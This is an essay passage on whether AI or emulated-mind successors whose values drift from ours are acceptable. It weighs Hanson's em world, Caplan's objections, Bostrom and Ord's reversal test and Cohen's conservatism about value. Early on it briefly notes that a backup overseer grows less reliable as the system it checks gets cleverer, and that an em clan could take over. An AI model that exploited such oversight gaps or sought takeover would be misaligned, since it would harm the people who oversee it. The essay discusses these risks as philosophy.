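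Bostrom's safety pact, in which an unaltered backup oversees the new version, might prevent obvious disasters, but the backup's approval would become less reliable as the new version became cleverer.

Anna Salamon took a middle position in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. She said that ems "have our values", but that a world of ems is not stable. Ems could design other AIs faster than we can, a single clan might take over, competition could erode their values, and editing could quickly make their brains inhuman. She thought ems would probably still improve our chances, mainly by giving us time. If a team were four years ahead of its rivals and its ems ran at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety.

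Four thousand years, or 160 human generations, is also long enough for the researchers' values to change. The team could reset them regularly, but the fresh copies would then have to study their predecessors' notes before they could add anything. A project long enough to solve the problem might therefore need researchers whose values could drift.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make ems come first. Ems require better computers, brain imaging and neuroscience, and progress in all three would also help people building brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further and argues that solving the whole problem would be wonderful but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be quite bad. A research programme that made progress would be much more likely to end up in that range.

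In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson gives a different reason for wanting ems to come first. If ordinary software took over most jobs first, designers would build trade, war and politics around systems that drew little on the brain's design. If ems came first, these institutions would suit human minds for longer, and ems would find ways to reuse parts of the brain in later software. He recommends this order to anyone who wants the distant future to contain more things like typical humans.

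So even Hanson thinks that the starting point affects how long our successors will resemble us. But he measures that time partly in doublings of the economy. Ten doublings would take 150 years at the present rate and ten months in an em world, so a legacy could last longer by his measure and still vanish within a few years.

Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. By 2026 this looked very unlikely. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that mapping one neuron's connections cost about $16,000 in 1986 and is projected to cost $1 by 2030. It estimates that mapping a whole human brain would cost $100 billion. A map doesn't show how the neurons behave, and researchers could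 record activity across almost an entire brain only in animals about as small as worms and fruit flies. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the gap between mapping and recording was widening. Hanson's book is now more useful as a thought experiment than as a forecast, although much of its economics would apply to any worker that an employer can copy, including an AI.

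### Verdicts on an em world

People who fear AI because of where its values start can welcome ems at first, as a commenter on Bensinger's post did, but this position becomes harder to defend as ems change. Suppose selection and editing turn ems into single-minded workers who care about nothing we care about, and someone elsewhere designs an AI with the same values. If the em world is acceptable because it began with people, then two civilisations that are now identical deserve opposite verdicts because of their histories. It is more reasonable to judge both by what they have become. Human origins are then only evidence about what a successor will value, and that evidence gets weaker with every round of selection.

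People who fear human drift as much as AI, as Nesov does, can condemn both civilisations without inconsistency. But to prevent the em world, they would have to stop people from making copies who would be glad to exist. Hanson thinks that regulating copying would take strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested a milder rule, under which all the copies of one person would count as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income, and would have to support themselves. Others asked what would happen when a copy had changed so much that it wanted to leave, and who would protect citizens who lived well from rivals who put all their resources into competing. The proposal also relied on a singleton, an authority strong enough to enforce the law on everybody.

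Hanson accepts both ems and AIs. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, Caplan drew out what this implies by getting him to rate possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage. His rating fell only to 4.9 if biological humans became extinct a year after that.

Caplan was horrified, and wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge loss when the whole future is at stake, and that Caplan's horror made sense only to someone who thought minds had to be made of the right atoms to matter. One reader asked Caplan how terrible it would be to wake up and find everyone in the world running on computers, with their minds unchanged and cheap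 robot bodies for all.

The reader's question is a good test of whether Caplan objects only to the material, because nobody has died in the case it describes, at least if copies preserve the people they copy. But in the future that Hanson rated at 4.9, nearly all the ems are copies of about a thousand people, and everyone else who was still alive has died without being copied. Someone who believes that ems are fully conscious could still find that appalling. On Hanson's scale, the gain from reaching the em stage is thirty times as large as the loss.

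Hanson compares people who reject the em world to parents who disown a child. Before they decide, he asks them to study what its inhabitants enjoy, what they are proud of, and how they would criticise us. If readers still want to disown these descendants, he says, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." The advice is fair, but the inhabitants' opinion is weak evidence that their world is good, because employers will have chosen people who like that life.

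Most readers who reject ems would also probably not be disowning their own descendants. Hanson defends AIs and ems by appealing to loyalty to one's lineage, yet in his forecast a thousand lineages make up nearly all of the em world. He could reply, as he does about leaving Earth, that a ban made in advance favours no lineage over another, but most of us can guess that we are not among the thousand most productive people alive. In 1994 Hanson advised people who did not want copies to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

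## Is resistance to value drift only status quo bias?

People who reject worlds of ems, AIs or strange descendants may simply prefer what they are used to. Hanson thinks most people would fear any future described to them vividly. If he is right, their fear of a particular future is poor evidence that it would be bad.

Two years after warning that competition might strip our descendants of everything we care about, Bostrom published a test for status quo bias with the philosopher Toby Ord. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) defines this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Bostrom and Ord were defending technologies that might raise human intelligence and did not discuss value drift, but they thought the test could apply to any quantity that can go up or down.

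### The evidence and the test

Some of their evidence comes from a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and only 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

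Status quo bias arises partly because people give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. In another experiment, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the experimenters said that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent did. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so people who give losses more weight will too often leave things as they are.

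Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be an improvement. If the person thinks that would be harmful too, they must think the present level is a local optimum, better than anything slightly above or below it. Few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if we happened to be at one. Unless the person can explain the coincidence, we have reason to suspect bias.

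Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations, and think that each can succeed in some cases but that none succeeds for intelligence:

- **Evolutionary adaptation.** Natural selection would have weeded out hearts that were too big or too small for the body. But circumstances change, and a sweet tooth that once kept people alive now makes them ill. Selection also favours reproduction, which is not the same as a good life.
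- **Transition costs.** The metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost more than it is worth.
- **Risk.** It may be prudent to stay put if a change could do much more harm than good. But unforeseen benefits count as well. Our ape-like ancestors, debating whether to become as clever as us, could not have foreseen poetry.
- **Effects on particular persons.** On some moral views, we should benefit only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. A radical enhancement might even replace an existing person with somebody else. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

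They also offer a double reversal test, which takes these considerations into account. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors can give people a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and surely they should. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were before the accident. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. If so, it is good for people to be cleverer than they were, and the therapy would have been worth having even without the accident.

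### The content of our values

Few of us would restore the values of 1800 or accept values picked at random from the distant future. We seem to think today's values are the best, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

This conclusion does not follow, because values can vary in many more than two directions. Suppose they can vary in a hundred independent ways, and that they are worse the further they are from the best values. If today's values are a distance *d* from the best, a random step of length *r* brings them closer only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the best values is greater than *r*/(2*d*). The chance of this is about 46 per cent for a step one-fiftieth as long as *d*, about 16 per cent for a step one-fifth as long, and less than one in ten million for a step as long as *d*. If values varied along a single line, the chance would be one-half in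 all three cases.

Someone can therefore reject both the values of 1800 and those of a random distant future while believing that our own values are badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord admit in a note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, even along a single dimension, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

The test is more useful for small changes in one value at a time, such as how much we care about the suffering of animals. A person who would object to caring slightly more and to caring slightly less should explain why the present amount is better than either. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would freeze the values of 2026, but hardly anyone in the dispute wants that. Yudkowsky's scheme would have changed our values wherever reflection supported a change. Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with the values of China in 2000 BC,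 so if he is biased, it is towards human values in general rather than present ones.

### The rate of drift and the amount of control

The speed of drift is a single quantity, so it suits the test better. Nesov wanted to end uncontrolled drift, so he does not favor the present speed. Bostrom and Ord similarly think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass their test. He objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over what their children are like, and he seems to think they already have too much.

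The test is harder for people who dread both a frozen culture and a faster one. On Hanson's account, the present speed of cultural change depends on how fast technology and the economy change, so it would be surprising if that speed were just right. These people might reply that it takes time to notice mistakes, and that schools, courts and families have adapted to the present pace. This is a good argument against Hanson's fiftyfold acceleration, but it hardly counts against a pace 10 per cent faster or slower than ours.

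People who tolerate drift face a similar question about control. Hanson observed in 2012 that we teach children values but recoil from indoctrinating them thoroughly. If he thinks either more or less control would make things worse, he should explain why the current amount is about right. He can point to the danger of a world government, but that explains only why we should not have much more control.

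### A double reversal for drift

Suppose a medicine that everyone needs gradually weakens people's concern for strangers. Schools introduce lessons that strengthen this concern just enough to keep it at today's level. Decades later, chemists remove the side effect. If the lessons continue, people will come to care about strangers more than we do. Most of us would not want the schools to drop the lessons, or the chemists to put the side effect back, to prevent this. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, we should then want such lessons now, even though no such medicine exists.

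In a second story, the medicine weakens respect for authority, and people need some of that respect to pay their taxes and stop at red lights. Schools again make up the difference with lessons, and then chemists remove the side effect. This time, most of us would want the lessons to stop before people became more obedient than we are. Our resistance to this change survives the double reversal, so it is not just a preference for whatever happens by default.

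In both stories, the lessons have kept today's values in place, so people still hold those values when they decide about the lessons. If they waited another twenty years, the population might be more obedient and see nothing wrong with that.

Drift also makes it hard to say what the status quo is. Keeping today's values would take interventions nobody has tried, and if we leave things alone, our values will change. A bias towards present values would therefore lead people to oppose drift, while a bias towards leaving things alone would lead them to accept it. Bostrom and Ord mention omission bias, which makes people prefer a harm caused by doing nothing to a smaller harm caused by acting. This may explain some of the tolerance for human drift, just as attachment to the familiar may explain some of the alarm about AI.

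### When the standard itself changes

When intelligence changes, people can still judge the results by roughly the same standard. Clever and less clever people both want cures for diseases, so they can agree on whether greater intelligence has helped. But a change in values also changes the standard by which people judge it. If each generation rates futures by how well they fit its own values, each will see its values as a local optimum and think that a change in any direction makes things worse. It is then no coincidence that people oppose change in every direction.

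This answer to Bostrom and Ord's challenge is too easy, because a slave-owner in 1800 or a paperclip-maximizing AI could have given it too. It explains why people prefer their own values but gives no one else a reason to agree. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

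Whether the answer is good enough depends on what makes values correct. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion has to admit that it would be very lucky if people in 2026 had got them all right, so the test still gives that person a reason to suspect bias. Someone who thinks that things are good or bad only from some point of view doesn't have to explain any such luck.

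Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, is sympathetic to judging alternatives by one's current attitudes. He asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. As a basketball player he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, but he doubts that he has to set his actual attitudes aside when he compares the two lives. Similarly, we might compare possible futures using our current values, even if we know that people in those futures would rank them differently.

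Reflective endorsement might be a steadier standard. People's values can fail to meet it, as Aristotle's did if reflection would have turned him against slavery. We can then ask people today whether they think further reflection would leave their values unchanged and, if so, why they happen to already hold the values that reflection would endorse.

But reflection has to start from some values, and people who start with different ones may never agree. A further difficulty, which Nebel's paper suggests, is that more information might not remove status quo bias. Economists have found the bias even in people who seemed to have all the relevant information. Philosophers could stipulate that an ideal judge ignores which option is the status quo, but this would assume that the bias is a mistake without showing it.

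Someone might therefore think about the distant future as carefully as anyone could and still prefer human ways of life because they are ours. Hanson could call this preference a prejudice that has survived reflection, while his critics could call it a value. They can't settle the disagreement by appealing to reflective endorsement until they agree on what reflection should remove.

### Partiality to what exists

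The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that such partiality could be reasonable. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. According to the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of his writings, Cohen began to work out this view when someone proposed that his Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding. His conservatism has little to do with party politics, and he firmly opposed the British Conservative Party.

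In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of that collection, Bader (2013) distinguishes three grounds for the bias. We may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it contains. We may value it because of its relationship to us. And we should accept some things as they come and not try to shape them. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate the first ground by supposing that Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material, and could carve an even better Eve if he destroyed the David. Cohen's principle implies that he should keep the David.

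Nebel uses this principle to defend some cases of status quo bias. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. Similarly, people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence might say that either change would damage a valuable existing way of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh what it destroys.

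Under the principle, people can resist drift away from music, or from love for their own children, without claiming that nothing could be better. They have much less reason to object to successors who live alongside us. If Michelangelo had enough material for both statues, admirers of the David would have no reason to stop him from carving Eve. Someone who shares Cohen's conservatism can oppose AIs that would displace human life, but has no similar objection to AIs that pursue strange aims in another solar system and leave ours alone.

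The principle also allows some kinds of change. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its character, but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues suggest that he could accept new plumbing but not a glass tower in the main quad. Much past drift has been like new plumbing, since people still marry and mourn, though in new ways. Replacing humanity with paperclippers would be more like demolishing the college. This gives people who reject parity a reason to treat the two changes differently, but human drift could also go well beyond new plumbing, for example if our descendants came to think love for their children was a weakness.

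It is less clear what there is to conserve, because future people do not yet have any values that drift could destroy. Pugh and colleagues raise this problem for genetic enhancement, and note that the principle may cover only changes to people alive now unless humanity itself counts as an existing thing.

Bader points out that a replacement, once it exists, gets the same protection. Suppose our culture is worth 10, and we add 2 to the value of whatever culture exists. We should then exchange ours for a culture worth 12.5, but not for one worth 11.5. If we drift into the 11.5 culture by mistake, it gets the bonus and counts as 13.5. Our descendants should then refuse the 12.5 culture that we ought to have chosen. The principle therefore gives each generation a reason to keep the culture it has, even if that culture came about by accident.

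Nebel does not extend this protection to injustice or harm, and Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen thought justice always came first. The principle therefore gave nobody in 1800 a reason to preserve slavery. But people have to use their own values to decide what is valuable and what is unjust, and many people in 1800 got this wrong.

The Bentham's Bulldog blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is just status quo bias turned into a theory. If people have the bias, we should expect the principle to appeal to them whether or not it is true. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) offers some support for the bias, suggesting that our inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value even when we cannot state our reasons for them. But an inclination that served our ancestors well may be a poor guide to AIs, just as a taste for sugar is a poor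 guide in a supermarket. The objection from bias is stronger, but it shows only that the principle's appeal is weak evidence for it, not that the principle is false. Nebel himself warns that people may give it too much weight.

### The test and the two objections

The reversal test weakens one version of Alarm. If someone fears a future only because its values would differ from today's, and cannot explain why today's should be the best, we have reason to suspect bias. But people can fear paperclippers without thinking that our values are anywhere near the best, so the test gives them little reason to worry less.

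Acceptance may also be partly due to bias. Suppose a civilisation of AIs had always designed each new generation and checked its values before switching it on. If one member proposed growing children instead, the others would probably think this reckless, because nobody could choose the children's values and the children would one day run everything. This suggests that we are calm about human drift partly because we are used to it. So people who use the descendants objection against Alarm cannot take Acceptance for granted.

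The any-successor objection depends on our being right to reject some successors. If rejecting paperclippers were only status quo bias, the test would prove too much, because we could dismiss any firm commitment in the same way. But many commitments pass the test easily. People who oppose torture, for example, would welcome any reduction in it, down to none, so they don't favor the current amount.

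Other commitments do imply that we are at an optimum, but they also explain why. Bostrom and Ord admit that when a person has an average level of welfare, raising or lowering it makes society less equal. Someone who cares about equality can therefore object to both. Similarly, when every citizen has one vote, it is unfair to give one of them two votes or none. A universe of paperclips would be bad because nobody would be left to enjoy anything, regardless of what we are used to.

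Some people may still be unable to say why they want human life to continue in roughly its present form. Bostrom and Ord would treat this as a reason to suspect status quo bias. Their reversal test would prove too much only if we took it as proof that these people are wrong.
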